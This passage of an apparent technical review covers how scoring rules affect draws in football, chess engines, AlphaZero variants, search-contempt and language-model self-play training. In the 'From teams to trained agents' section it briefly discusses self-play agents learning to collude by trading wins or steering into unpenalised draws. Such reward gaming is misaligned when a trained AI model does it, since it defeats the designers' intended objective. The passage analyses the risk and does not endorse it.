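Sports leagues have changed the value of a draw while leaving the rest of the game almost the same, which allows before-and-after comparisons that the sumo and Pommerman experiments lack. English league football long gave two points for a win and one for a draw. In 1981, the Football League raised a win to three points after decades of falling attendances, which it blamed on dull play. FIFA did the same for the 1994 World Cup, and the other important leagues changed in the same period (Haugen and Heen, 2018, *Point Score Systems and Cooperative Incentives*).

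### Football points on the common scale

Suppose a win earns w points, a draw earns δ and a loss earns nothing. On the scale where a win is +1 and a loss −1, the draw value is

d = 2δ/w − 1.

The value of a draw, d, is 0 when a win earns two points and −1/3 when it earns three. By the draw-value threshold, a gamble under the three-point rule is worth taking when its chance of winning, p, is more than half its chance of losing, q, because a team in a level match gains two points by scoring the winning goal and loses one by conceding it.

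The table also shows what two teams earn if each wins one of their two matches, compared with drawing both.

| Points for win, draw, loss | Draw value d | A gamble pays if | Points per game, one win each | Points per game, two draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0 | p > q | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 0 | −1/3 | p > q/2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4, 1, 0 | −1/2 | p > q/3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 0, 0 | −1 | p > 0 | 1 | 0 |

Football's penalty is thus milder than the −0.5 that Huang and colleagues used in simulated sumo.

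Raising a win from two points to three gives a level team more reason to attack and a leading team more reason to defend. If the opponent equalises, the leading team now loses two points instead of one, and it still gains no points by extending its lead. The effect on goals could therefore go either way.

*The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage* (Del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons, 2009) summarises a model by Brocas and Carrillo in which teams attack more to break a tie late in the match, when the opponent has little time to reply. Weaker teams defend more at the start so that they are still level by then. The model predicts more defensive play on average.

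### Draws and goals after the change

Studies of many countries mostly find fewer draws. *Incentives and Outcomes in a Strategic Setting* (2010) covers 35 countries over 30 years and reports a statistically significant rise in goals and fall in the share of draws. *Does the Three-Point Rule Make Soccer More Exciting?* (Lee and Parinduri, 2013) reports that the effects were smaller in Europe and that goals fell in Germany, Austria and the Czech Republic.

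*Why the three-point rule failed to sufficiently reduce the number of draws* compares 118,148 matches in 24 countries, covering ten seasons before the rule took effect and ten after. Draws fell from 28.7% to 25.4% of matches, and goals rose from 2.59 to 2.77 per match. The study also estimates how many draws would occur if teams' scoring rates depended on their strength and home advantage but not on the current score. The actual number was 30% above this estimate under the old rule and 18% above it under the new one.

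The study attributes the remaining excess to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, typically by a factor of about 2.25. A team that thinks of the point for a draw as already its own then weighs losing that point more heavily than gaining two more. With this weighting, a gamble is worth taking only when p exceeds 1.125q, instead of q/2. But match results can't be used to tell loss aversion from a tactical habit of playing cautiously when the score is level.

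Results from single countries are less consistent. Haugen and Heen find that 27% of matches in the English top division were draws both between 1946 and 1981 and afterwards. This comparison has no control group, so other changes in the game over such long periods could hide an effect of a few percentage points.

Two studies of Germany's top division, the Bundesliga, reach opposite conclusions. Dilger and Geyer, in *Are Three Points for a Win Really Better Than Two?*, used German cup matches as a control because cup ties award no league points. They found fewer draws and more narrow wins in the league after the rule change. Lee and Parinduri object that the draw rates in the two competitions had begun to diverge before the change. After it, the cup's draw rate rose, while the league's did not fall immediately. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from the rise in cup draws.

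Lee and Parinduri instead used a regression discontinuity design, fitting a smooth trend over time and looking for a jump when the rule changed. In 9,560 Bundesliga matches from the 1980 to 2010 seasons, the share of decisive matches rose by about one percentage point at the change, with a standard error of four percentage points. Goals rose by 0.14 per match, with a standard error of 0.17. They found no evidence that the rule made matches more decisive.

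That result does not rule out a small effect. A 95% interval for the change in decisive matches runs from about −7 to +9 percentage points, which includes the 3.3-point rise that would match the fall in draws across the 24 countries. The method can also miss a response that builds up over several seasons, although Lee and Parinduri see no sign of one in the trend. Most of these findings fit a fall in draws of a few percentage points, larger in some countries than in others.

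According to Stockholm University, Gebrenegus Ghilagaber and Parfait Munezero used a statistical model to look for a break in football results around the rule change. They found a significant fall in draws but no sign that football had become more offensive, as teams scored enough to win and then defended.

### Fouls and defence by the leading team

The clearest evidence on how teams changed their play comes from Spain. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Garicano and Palacios-Huerta compared the same teams in the league and in a competition whose incentives had not changed. Teams tried harder both to attack and to disrupt their opponents, and the total number of goals did not change. When ahead, they used more defenders, scored less and allowed fewer attempts on goal. Attendance fell. An LSE review of a later book by Palacios-Huerta reports significant increases in fouls and yellow cards.

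Del Corral and colleagues point out a weakness in the choice of seasons, 1994/95 and 1998/99. In the second season, a new rule made tackling from behind punishable by dismissal. Comparing the league with another competition should remove much of this problem if referees applied the new rule equally in both.

Del Corral and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the last Spanish season under the old points with the first under the new ones. They counted red cards, which send a player off, by whether the player's team was winning, drawing or losing at the time.

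| State of the match for the player's team | Red cards per match, 1994/95 | Red cards per match, 1995/96 |
|---|---|---|
| Losing | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Drawing | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Winning | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The increase in red cards for winning teams remained after del Corral and colleagues controlled for the teams, the referee, the minute and the size of the lead. Red cards overall did not differ significantly between the seasons, because losing teams received fewer in the second. However, the rates imply only about 27 red cards for winning teams in the first season and 60 in the second, and the study did not use another competition as a control.

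In Portugal, favourites and underdogs responded differently. Reviews of *Changing rewards in contests* (Guedes and Machado, 2002) agree that underdogs became more defensive. According to del Corral and colleagues, underdogs also scored fewer goals, while the teams that the betting market favoured scored more. Attacking may not be worthwhile for an underdog even at d = −1/3. If it wins 10% of the time by attacking and loses 60%, p is 0.1, far below q/2, which is 0.3. Such a team has reason to defend more when the favourite attacks more.

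Lee and Parinduri found one significant effect in Germany. Teams losing at half-time scored about 0.12 more goals in the second half, or 15% more. They tested many outcomes, so one significant result could be due to chance, but it fits the incentives, because a team that comes back to win now earns three points instead of two.

### Rules that changed only some draws

For three seasons from 1984/85, Bulgaria gave no points for a goalless draw and kept one point for every other draw. On the common scale, a goalless draw was worth −1 and a 1–1 draw 0. Goalless draws fell from 8.5% to 2.6% of matches, and goals rose from 2.66 to 3.18 per match, according to the data in *Why the three-point rule failed to sufficiently reduce the number of draws*. These changes were much larger than those produced by the three-point rule, but 1–1 draws became more common. Two teams could avoid the penalty and still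 draw by scoring one goal each. The evidence covers only one league, and the seasons just before and after also had unusually many goals, so the rule may not explain the whole increase in goals.

In the early 1980s, the League of Ireland tried to make visiting teams attack. For one season, it gave four points for an away win and two for an away draw, and three for a home win and one for a home draw. Dargahi and Reilly find that the draw rate did not fall. This may be because a draw was worth exactly half a win to the visitors, so d was 0 and gambling from a level score still helped them only if it won more often than it lost. Only for the home team was d negative, at −1/3.

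From the 1999/2000 season, North America's National Hockey League gave a team that lost in overtime one point instead of none. Fewer games ended in ties, but del Corral and colleagues cite Abrevaya's finding that more games went into overtime. The two teams shared two points if a game was won in normal time and three if it was won in overtime, so teams that were level near the end of normal time could both gain by playing safe until overtime.

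### Teams that trade wins

The three-point rule is not zero-sum, because a decisive match awards three points in total and a draw only two. Most football teams play each other twice a season, at home and away. If two teams agree to win one match each, both average 1.5 points per game, compared with 1 if they draw twice. Under the two-point rule they would average 1 either way. Haugen and Heen base their case against the three-point rule on this difference, and Shepotylo (2010), in *Three-Point-For-Win in Soccer*, also warns that the rule encourages collusion.

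The gain over honest play is smaller, since honest matches often have a winner too. If two equal teams draw a share D of their games, they average 1.5 − D/2 points each per game. Trading wins adds D/2, so the incentive to trade wins grows with the draw rate. The gain is about 0.13 points per game when 25% of games are draws, and 0.49 at the 98% draw rate of AlphaZero's one-minute games.

The incentive to trade wins disappears if one team is clearly stronger. If 25% of games are draws, the stronger team gains from the deal only if it would win fewer than about 42% of games played honestly. The deal is also hard to enforce, because a team that has already received its win does better by drawing or winning the second match than by losing it as promised. The prospect of meeting again can discourage this, since a team that breaks its word may not get another deal.

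Haugen and Heen looked for signs of such deals in 25 European leagues. Equal teams should draw more often than unequal ones, so among leagues without such deals, those with closely matched teams should have more draws. Haugen and Heen found no such relationship, which they consider suspicious but not proof. The test is weak because its margin of error allows a difference in draw rates of almost eight percentage points between the most and least balanced leagues, so honest play could have produced the data.

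### Chess points and deciding games

Chess normally gives one point for a win and half a point for a draw, so d = 0 and two players who trade wins score no more than if they had drawn both games. Haugen and Heen note that the three-point system has been discussed and tested in chess because so many games are drawn, but that the usual points remain. The Bilbao Masters, an elite tournament, adopted three points for a win in 2008.

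A tournament can also follow each draw with a deciding game. Norway Chess has used Armageddon games for this since 2019. Under the scoring system it introduced in 2020, a player who wins the main game gets 3 points. After a draw, the winner of the Armageddon game gets 1.5 points and the loser gets 1. Equal players therefore expect 1.25 points from a draw, so d = −1/6 and a gamble is worthwhile when p exceeds about 0.71q.

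Adding a decider does not by itself discourage draws. Haugen and Heen describe hockey leagues that give 3 points for a win in normal time, 2 for a win in overtime and 1 for a loss in overtime. If two equal teams draw in normal time, they each get 1.5 points on average, so d = 0. A team that wins 80% of its deciders gets 1.8 points on average, or d = +0.2, and has reason to aim for overtime.

A single chess tournament is too short to measure the effect of such rules. If ten players each play one another once, there are 45 games. With a true draw rate of 60%, chance alone can produce an observed rate anywhere from about 45% to 75%. Inviting different players the next year adds more variation.

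### From teams to trained agents

The threshold, the reason to protect a lead and the value of trading wins all follow from maximising expected points, so they also apply to a trained agent whose return has the same structure. As in the Bulgarian case, if only some draws carry a penalty, agents can learn to reach the draws that don't.

Trading wins is less likely in ordinary self-play, where each player is trained on its own return from a single game. With d = −1/3, a player that loses on purpose gets −1 instead of the −1/3 it would get for a draw, so training discourages it. Training no longer discourages deliberate losses if the program maximises the sum of both players' returns, because a decisive game then scores 0 and a draw −2/3. Agents that remember earlier games and expect to meet again could also learn to take turns winning.

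The size of football's response to a points change does not carry over to self-play training. Football teams can nearly always take more risk, and their matches remain uncertain at any level of skill. In chess, changing the value of a draw has less effect as play becomes more accurate. An agent that maximises its expected return also has no loss aversion unless its designers build it in, so it might respond more strongly than people do to the same change in points. It can also find small advantages over millions of games, while a football team plays only a few dozen league matches a season.

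Clubs value points for the league position and money they bring. Feddersen, Humphreys and Soebbing (2012), in *Contest Incentives in European Football*, studied 31,746 matches in ten leagues and found that clubs' effort varied with what they could still gain or lose in the standings. A team that needs one point on the last day to avoid relegation values a draw as highly as a win, whatever the scoring rule. Fatigue and the risk of suspension also affect how much a team is willing to attack or foul. None of these factors affects an agent in self-play unless it is part of the game or the agent's return.

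## Getting decisive games by changing rules, starting positions or search

Designers can also keep the returns at +1, 0 and −1 but change the games the program plays. They can alter the rules, start from positions that favour one side, or change how the program picks its moves in training. A new rule or starting position can change the result of perfect play, which a draw value between −1 and +1 cannot do.

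### Nine altered forms of chess

AlphaZero learned ordinary chess and nine variants separately, so comparing their draw rates shows how much a single rule can affect them. The rates below are calculated from the counts in Tomašev and colleagues' charts, which cover 10,000 games of each form at one second a move and 1,000 at one minute a move.

| Form of chess | Rule change | Draws, 1 second | Draws, 1 minute | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute |
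|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 71.9% | 89.4% | 56.8% | 54.0% |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may also move two squares from the rank after their starting rank | 81.0% | 96.7% | 53.6% | 50.9% |
| No-castling | Neither side may castle | 84.4% | 96.8% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Stalemate=win | Stalemating the opponent wins | 86.1% | 97.1% | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 87.8% | 98.1% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
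| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may also move one square sideways | 88.2% | 98.0% | 52.8% | 50.5% |
| Ordinary chess | None | 88.2% | 97.9% | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| Pawn one square | Pawns may never move two squares | 88.9% | 98.8% | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| No-castling (10) | Neither side may castle in the first ten moves | 90.0% | 98.5% | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may also move one square backwards | 91.6% | 99.0% | 51.1% | 50.1% |

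The one-minute counts for Semi-torpedo add up to 997 games, so its draw rate could be slightly different.

Torpedo, Semi-torpedo, No-castling and Stalemate=win had the fewest draws at both speeds, and Pawn-back had the most. Every form of chess had more draws with longer thinking time. In Torpedo, the share of decisive games fell from 28.1% to 10.6%, which is still about five times the 2.1% for ordinary chess at one minute a move.

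At one minute a move, the other differences are small. Stalemate=win produced 29 decisive games in 1,000, compared with 21 for ordinary chess. In *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, Tomašev and colleagues estimated how likely such a difference is to be real by drawing many pairs of draw rates that fit the observed counts and checking how often one form had the lower rate. The probability that each of the four most decisive forms has a lower draw rate than ordinary chess is at least 99.9% at one second a move and at least 87% at one minute.

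Part of the difference could come from how well AlphaZero learned each game. The researchers gave every version of chess the same training, but they had no outside opponents to test the programs against, so they assumed that their strength was similar. If AlphaZero played Torpedo less accurately than ordinary chess, its Torpedo games would be more decisive for that reason too.

### Why some rules lead to fewer draws

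Extra pawn moves speed up attacks and give the players more to calculate. In 28.7% of the one-second Torpedo games, a pawn promoted with a two-square move. Without castling, players have more trouble getting their kings to safety. Pawn-back chess helps the defender instead, because a pawn can return to protect a square it left undefended. Doggers's *New AlphaZero Paper Explores Chess Variants* reports that the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who helped design the study, judged that this makes it slightly harder for White to win.

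Counting stalemate as a win had the smallest effect of the four rule changes, although it looks like the most direct way to remove draws. Tomašev and colleagues report that 37.2% of the decisive one-second games in this form, about 519, ended in stalemate. But there were only 213 more decisive games than in ordinary chess, so most of the stalemates probably replaced ordinary wins. AlphaZero often chose stalemate when it could also have given checkmate. Friedel (2020) reports in *AlphaZero/Kramnik* that Kramnik had expected a larger effect. Kramnik concluded that the weaker side can nearly always defend without relying on stalemate.

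Without castling, a much larger share of games was decisive among human players than in AlphaZero's self-play. At the first No-castling tournament, held in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of the games were decisive, compared with 15.6% of AlphaZero's games at one second a move and 3.2% at one minute. The players in Chennai had little time to think and no established opening theory to follow, so they had many chances to go wrong. Kramnik expected the rule to produce more decisive games until players worked out new openings, so the effect on people may shrink with experience.

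### The larger advantage for White

The four most decisive forms of chess also gave White the highest scores at both speeds. In Torpedo, White won 2,086 of the one-second games and Black won 723. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that rules that favour attack help the side that moves first. White's score can also rise without a fall in the draw rate. In one-second games, Pawn-sideways had the same draw rate as ordinary chess, but White scored a percentage point more because it won a larger share of the decisive games.

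The draw-margin model can separate the first-move advantage from the size of the errors. With the margin set to 1, Torpedo's results imply a first-move advantage of 0.31 at both one second and one minute, while the error scale falls from 0.51 to 0.30. For ordinary chess at one second, the advantage was about 0.12 and the error scale 0.35. White therefore starts closer to a winning advantage in Torpedo, and at one second the players' errors are also larger relative to the margin.

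An advantage of 0.31 is still far below 1, so on this estimate Torpedo is also a draw under perfect play, and its draw rate would keep rising as the program improved. The new rule delays that rise, and in the meantime the results carry more information for training. At one second a move, the variance of the return is about 0.26 in Torpedo and 0.12 in ordinary chess. At one minute a move, it is 0.10 in Torpedo and 0.02 in ordinary chess.

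A more decisive game may offer fewer sound openings, which matters because self-play training needs varied games. Tomašev and colleagues used each trained network's move probabilities to estimate the number of plausible sequences for the first 20 plies. They found about 2.6 trillion for ordinary chess, 1.3 trillion for Torpedo and 1.0 trillion for No-castling. Pawn one square, a slower game, had about 82,000 trillion.

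The reported negative correlation between variety and decisiveness has clear exceptions. Semi-torpedo was the second most decisive form and had about 20 times as many plausible sequences as ordinary chess. No-castling (10) was among the most drawish and had only about half as many as ordinary chess. A designer can therefore find rules that make a game more decisive without narrowing its openings.

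### Why an unbalanced start produces decisive games

Changing the first few moves can have about as much effect as changing the rules. Tomašev and colleagues also had AlphaZero play 1,000 one-second games from each of several openings that experts consider slightly inferior. In ordinary chess, 25.7% of games from the Dutch Defence were decisive, compared with 22.2% from the Alekhine Defence, 21.8% from the Chigorin Defence and 11.8% from the normal starting position. AlphaZero chose its first 20 plies partly at random in games from the normal starting position, but always played its preferred move in games from the fixed openings.

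These three openings are defences for Black, and White won most of the decisive games. In the draw-margin model, a poor opening raises White's starting advantage x, so Black's later mistakes don't have to add as much for White to reach the margin. The table shows this effect with the margin at 1 and the error scale at 0.2, which is close to the latest value Stockfish's developers fitted to its games.

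The last column gives the share of pairs of games in which one program would score more than the other if two equally strong programs played each opening twice, once from each side.

| Starting advantage x | Favoured side wins | Draws | Variance of the return | Pairs with a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.01 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 92% | 0.07 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 27% | 73% | 0.20 | 39% |
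| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 73% | 27% | 0.20 | 39% |
| 1.5 | 92% | 8% | 0.07 | 14% |
| 2.0 | 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 1% |

Decisive games become more common as the advantage x grows, but the variance of the results is highest when x equals the margin. Beyond that point, the favoured side wins so reliably that the results carry little information. Even at its peak, the variance is only a quarter of what it would be in a balanced game without draws, because the other side almost never wins.

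At x = 1, the favoured side has an expected return of +0.5. Policy-gradient training with a baseline therefore makes a successful defence more likely, even though a draw still returns 0. Armageddon scoring has a similar effect, but it changes the returns.

An opening exactly at the margin (x = 1) would produce half wins and half draws however small the errors. Real openings lie somewhat to one side, and as play becomes more accurate, their results move towards all draws or all wins. With x = 0.8, the favoured side wins 27% of games at an error scale of 0.2, but only 2% at 0.05. With x = 1.2, it wins 73% and 98% respectively. Stronger programs therefore need more carefully chosen openings. Under perfect play, each opening would always produce the same result, so even unbalanced openings would provide no signal.

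AlphaZero's games include an example on each side of the margin. When Tomašev and colleagues combined the Chigorin Defence with the Pawn-sideways rule, White won 72% of the games at one second a move and drew 27%. Solving the model for these results gives x of about 1.5, so better play should remove the draws. In a smaller sample at one minute a move, White won every game. The King's Gambit gave Black a substantial advantage at one second a move, but with more thinking time most games were drawn, so Black's advantage is probably still inside the margin.

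### Paired openings in checkers and engine championships

An unbalanced opening is fair if both players get to play each side. Tournament checkers has long used this method. Officials draw a three-move opening, called a ballot, by lot from an approved list, and the players play it twice, switching sides for the second game. The list leaves out openings that experts consider lost, so perfect players would still draw. Ballots make play more decisive by leading to positions that are harder to defend or less familiar to the players.

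TCEC, the championship for chess programs, uses openings that give one side a comfortable advantage. By its 23rd season, the programs had become so strong that organisers needed such openings to separate them, the African Chess Confederation reports. The programs take turns with the favoured side. In the season 27 superfinal, Jeroen Noomen chose the openings, and 47% of the games were draws, according to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025).

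The draw rate has fallen over several years. The table shows results for the 100-game superfinals that Stockfish won, taken from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

| Season | Opponent | Stockfish wins | Draws | Opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (2018–19) | Leela Chess Zero | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| 20 (2020–21) | Leela Chess Zero | 14 | 78 | 8 |
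| 23 (2022) | Leela Chess Zero | 27 | 63 | 10 |
| 25 (2023) | Leela Chess Zero | 27 | 50 | 23 |
| 27 (2024–25) | Leela Chess Zero | 35 | 47 | 18 |
| 28 (2025) | Leela Chess Zero | 36 | 43 | 21 |
| 29 (2026) | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

More biased openings explain why Stockfish both won and lost more games in season 29 than in season 14. If both programs had improved and the openings had stayed the same, draws should have become more common. A widening gap between the programs could explain some of Stockfish's extra wins, but not the rise in its losses from nine to 23.

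Some of these decisive games are weak evidence of which program is stronger. If an opening is too unbalanced, both programs win with the favoured side and the pair ends 1–1. The season 23 superfinal began with such an opening. Chessdom's *Stockfish with a solid lead at the TCEC Superfinal halfway mark* lists a season 29 pair in the Robatsch Defence in which White won both games. A program gains a lead mainly by winning with the favoured side and drawing with the other. Winning from both sides is rare. When Stockfish did so in season 28, *Season 28 superfinal games 41-50* (2025) noted that this had not happened in a superfinal for a long time.

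A randomised starting position can still be balanced. Fischer random chess shuffles the pieces on the first rank into one of 960 arrangements, usually the same for both sides. In TCEC's Fischer random final of November 2020, Stockfish and Leela drew 42 of 50 games, according to Chessdom. In their July 2022 final they drew only 20 of 50, but the results alone don't show whether the organisers had chosen more biased positions.

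Self-play training can use unbalanced openings as tournaments do, with the program playing both sides. The designer has to estimate which openings lie near the margin between a draw and a win, and update the choice as the program improves. A program that always starts with an advantage or a disadvantage also gets less practice in the balanced positions it will meet in ordinary games.

### Temperature

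AlphaZero's training games already contain deliberate randomness, which makes them more varied and more decisive. After the search, the program can choose a move a with a probability that depends on N(a), the number of visits the search gave it:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / (sum of N(b)^(1/τ) over all moves b).

The temperature τ controls how often the program departs from its preferred move. If the search gives three moves 600, 300 and 100 visits, the program plays them with the following probabilities.

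| Temperature τ | Move with 600 visits | Move with 300 visits | Move with 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how temperature affects draws with a modified version of Leela Chess Zero. The program played 100 games against itself under each of two temperature schedules, with 1,000 visits per move. About 95% of the games were draws under the low schedule (a ratio of decisive to drawn games of 0.05), compared with 42% under the high schedule (a ratio of 1.38). Joshi does not give the temperatures because they changed during each game.

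Some of the extra decisive games come from moves that the search had already rated as mistakes. If the third move in the example loses, a program with τ = 1 still plays it 10% of the time. AlphaZero's training then uses the loss as the target for every earlier position in the game, including those the program played well. Over many games, the network learns the average result for a player that sometimes samples bad moves.

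### How search-contempt works

Joshi's alternative, search-contempt, keeps the temperature low and changes the search. When the program considers the opponent's replies, it gives the opponent a limited amount of search. Leela's ordinary contempt setting instead shifts the estimated win, draw and loss probabilities.

The method has one new parameter, N_scl, which sets that limit. For each move that the program has to choose, the search works like this:

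1. At positions where the program itself is to move, the search follows AlphaZero's usual rule, which favours promising and seldom-visited moves.
2. At positions where the opponent is to move, the search also follows the usual rule at first.
3. Once an opponent position has received N_scl visits, the search freezes the distribution of visits over the opponent's replies.
4. On each later visit, the search picks a reply at random from the frozen distribution, however good or bad the replies turn out to be. Joshi calls this step Thompson sampling.
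5. The search continues below the chosen reply, so it can still improve the program's own answers.

Suppose N_scl is 5 and the program is considering a trap. In the first five visits after the trap, the search tries the opponent's reply A three times and reply B twice. Further search shows that A is a mistake worth +0.6 to the program, while B refutes the trap and is worth −0.4. An ordinary search would move nearly all its later visits to B, so the trap's value would approach −0.4. Search-contempt freezes the proportions at 60% A and 40% B, so the value stays at 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × (−0.4) = +0.20. It would therefore choose the trap over a quiet move worth 0, whereas an ordinary search would choose the quiet move. A reply that received none of the first five visits has a frozen probability of zero, so the search never tries it at that position.

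In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the program that runs a full search on its turn, so it may well find B. The program then has a worse position and may lose. Setting traps therefore produces wins for both sides without adding random moves after the search.

In one self-play game that Joshi describes, the position was roughly equal and an ordinary search preferred a quiet rook move. Search-contempt advanced a pawn instead, because the network valued the resulting position at 0.004. A deeper search valued the same position at −0.82, close to a loss. Joshi thinks such games help training because they reach positions that the network misjudges, and the results can then correct it.

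The two copies cannot share one search tree because each treats the other's positions differently, so the program has to discard the tree after every move. Search-contempt also does not entirely replace temperature. Self-play games repeated one another for longer under the low temperature schedule than under the high one, and changing N_scl made little difference. Joshi therefore proposes using temperature for variety early in the game and N_scl to control the share of draws.

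### Results in ordinary chess

When the limit N_scl was 1,000,000, the search behaved like AlphaZero's and most games were draws. Decisive games became more common when N_scl fell below 50, and at N_scl = 1 they outnumbered draws by more than 2.5 to 1.

The published figures are inconsistent about the best setting. Joshi recommends N_scl = 5 because the ratio there is about 1, but also writes that it reaches 1 at N_scl = 8. In the comparison with high temperature, N_scl = 5 has a ratio of 1.38. With 100 games per setting, these differences could be due to chance. The 95% interval for 58 decisive games is about 48 to 68, which includes the 50 that would give a ratio of 1.

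It is also unclear why the target ratio should be 1. Joshi argues that training needs roughly equal numbers of wins, draws and losses, but equal numbers would give a ratio of 2. Equal numbers also maximize the entropy of the result at 1.58 bits, although a ratio of 1 with equal wins and losses gives only slightly less, 1.5 bits. No experiment compared how well networks learn from games with different ratios.

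Joshi then played a match between the two ways of producing decisive games. Search-contempt with N_scl = 5 and low temperature faced ordinary search with high temperature, both with 1,000 visits per move. Both settings gave a ratio of 1.38 in self-play. Search-contempt won 37 games, drew 46 and lost 17.

That is a score of 60%, or a lead of 70 rating points. If the games were independent, the 95% interval for the score runs from about 53% to 67%, or a lead of roughly 20 to 120 points. The match is good evidence that search-contempt was stronger against this opponent, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

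The choice of opponent may have helped search-contempt, because high temperature makes the ordinary search play some inferior moves, and search-contempt chooses moves that do well against inferior replies. Testing both versions against the same strong third program would compare their general quality better. Even then, playing strength would be only an indirect measure of what a network can learn from the games.

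### Queen odds

Search-contempt suits games in which the opponent really is weaker. In queen odds, one side starts without its queen, so it needs serious mistakes from the opponent to win. Joshi tested both searches against a fixed opponent, with these win rates:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

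Ordinary search did worse at 20,000 positions than at 800. Deeper search found good replies for the opponent and rated its own traps lower, so its play became more like normal chess. Search-contempt kept the opponent's assumed replies imperfect and used the extra search to improve its own play.

Joshi does not report how many games these rates are based on, so readers cannot calculate their uncertainty. The gap at 20,000 positions is large enough that chance could explain it only if there were very few games. Joshi also reports that Leela's odds-playing programs gained about 150 rating points against people online.

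These results do not carry over directly to self-play. The frozen replies represent an opponent who does make such mistakes, as in queen odds, but a self-play opponent searches as deeply as the program and would play better moves than those replies. Because the network is trained to match the search's visits, it would also learn to favour traps until its value estimates became accurate enough for the search to reject them.

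### The untested training plan

AlphaZero used 44 million training games, which Joshi estimates cost tens of millions of dollars. Joshi expects AlphaZero-style training with search-contempt to need hundreds of thousands of games and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

The proposed schedule starts with 1,000 visits per move and N_scl = 5. After about 3,000 games, the designer retrains the network and chooses a new N_scl that brings the ratio of decisive to drawn games back to about 1. When N_scl stops changing, after perhaps 30,000 games, the designer doubles the number of visits and repeats the process.

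Joshi calls the schedule plausible but speculative, and did not run it. The main support for the low number of games is that about 200,000 games were enough to train Leela's special networks for odds chess. Those networks were adjusted from ones that already played ordinary chess well, and the proposed schedule also starts from a strong network. Neither gives much evidence about how many games it takes to learn from random play, when the network's values are too inaccurate to tell a trap from an ordinary mistake. AlphaZero's 44 million games are also an old benchmark, since Braun's program became strong from a random start in 3.25 million games without search-contempt. A fair test would train two networks from the same random start with the same computing power and change only the search.

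## Draws when language models train against themselves

Researchers usually train language models on games to improve their reasoning in mathematics, science and logic, whereas AlphaZero trains on chess to become good at chess. Small zero-sum text games are convenient for this because the model can generate as many as it needs and nobody has to grade its answers. SPAG (2024) trains on one word game, Adversarial Taboo, and updates the model from stored games. SPIRAL (Liu et al., 2025) trains on three games and updates the model on games it has just played.

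Nobody needs these models to win at tic-tac-toe, so a draw matters only through its effect on training.

### SPIRAL's three games and six baselines

SPIRAL's games are tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. In Kuhn poker, each player receives one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king, and the players then check, bet, call or fold. In Simple Negotiation, the players hold wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, value these goods differently, and take turns proposing trades. The player whose holdings have gained more value by the end wins.

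All three games can probably end in a draw. A single hand of Kuhn poker always has a winner, but the reasoning samples in Liu and colleagues' paper refer to earlier rounds and running chip counts, so a game consists of several hands and the players can finish with equal chips.

One model plays both seats, and one seat may be better than the other. SPIRAL keeps a separate baseline b for each game and seat, six in all, and updates it with the player's return R after every game:

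b ← 0.95b + 0.05R.

The advantage is the reward minus the baseline, R − b. If the baselines in tic-tac-toe are +0.3 for the first player and −0.3 for the second, a draw has an advantage of about −0.3 for the first player and +0.3 for the second. Each further draw moves both baselines 5% closer to 0. After 14 draws in a row, the baselines have roughly halved, and so has the effect of another draw.

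Training without these baselines failed. The model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the high variance of the updates, not to draws. With the baselines, 400 training steps raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight reasoning tests. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7%.

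SPIRAL does not report a draw rate. Its win rates for the two seats add up to 100% at every stage, so they either exclude draws or divide them between the seats.

### Draw rates on SPIRAL's games and on generated games

Li and colleagues recorded draw rates on SPIRAL's three games and on a larger set written by the language model GPT-5. The larger set contains 26 new games: 13 on a grid, nine card games with betting, and four negotiations. GPT-5 writes only the rules of each game, and fixed code assigns the returns, so every generated game is zero-sum. A second language model then writes the same game from its description alone, and the two versions must agree on the results of 60 test matches.

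Each model first learned to imitate games that a larger model had played against itself. It then trained by self-play for 200 steps, either on SPIRAL's games or on 22 of the new ones. The table gives the average draw rate in the first 20 and the last 20 steps. CRAB is the baseline Li and colleagues propose.

| Model | SPIRAL's games, SPIRAL's baseline | New games, SPIRAL's baseline | New games, CRAB |
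|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 7.1% → 25.0% | 5.7% → 10.9% | 7.4% → 5.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 9.5% → 30.7% | 4.2% → 15.2% | 4.3% → 14.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 12.7% → 29.4% | 3.4% → 10.8% | 3.6% → 11.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 9.9% → 30.7% | 3.0% → 12.5% | 2.7% → 11.1% |

The draw rate rose from 7–13% to 25–31% on SPIRAL's games but stayed between about 3% and 15% on the new games. Li and colleagues conclude that drifting into draws is a problem for a few hand-written games and that using a broad set of games removes it.

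The second half of that conclusion is too strong. Draws also became more common in seven of the eight runs on the new games, and in six of them the rate at least tripled. That is about the same proportional rise as on SPIRAL's games, though from a lower starting rate. The averages cover only the beginning and the end of training, so they don't show whether the rise had levelled off.

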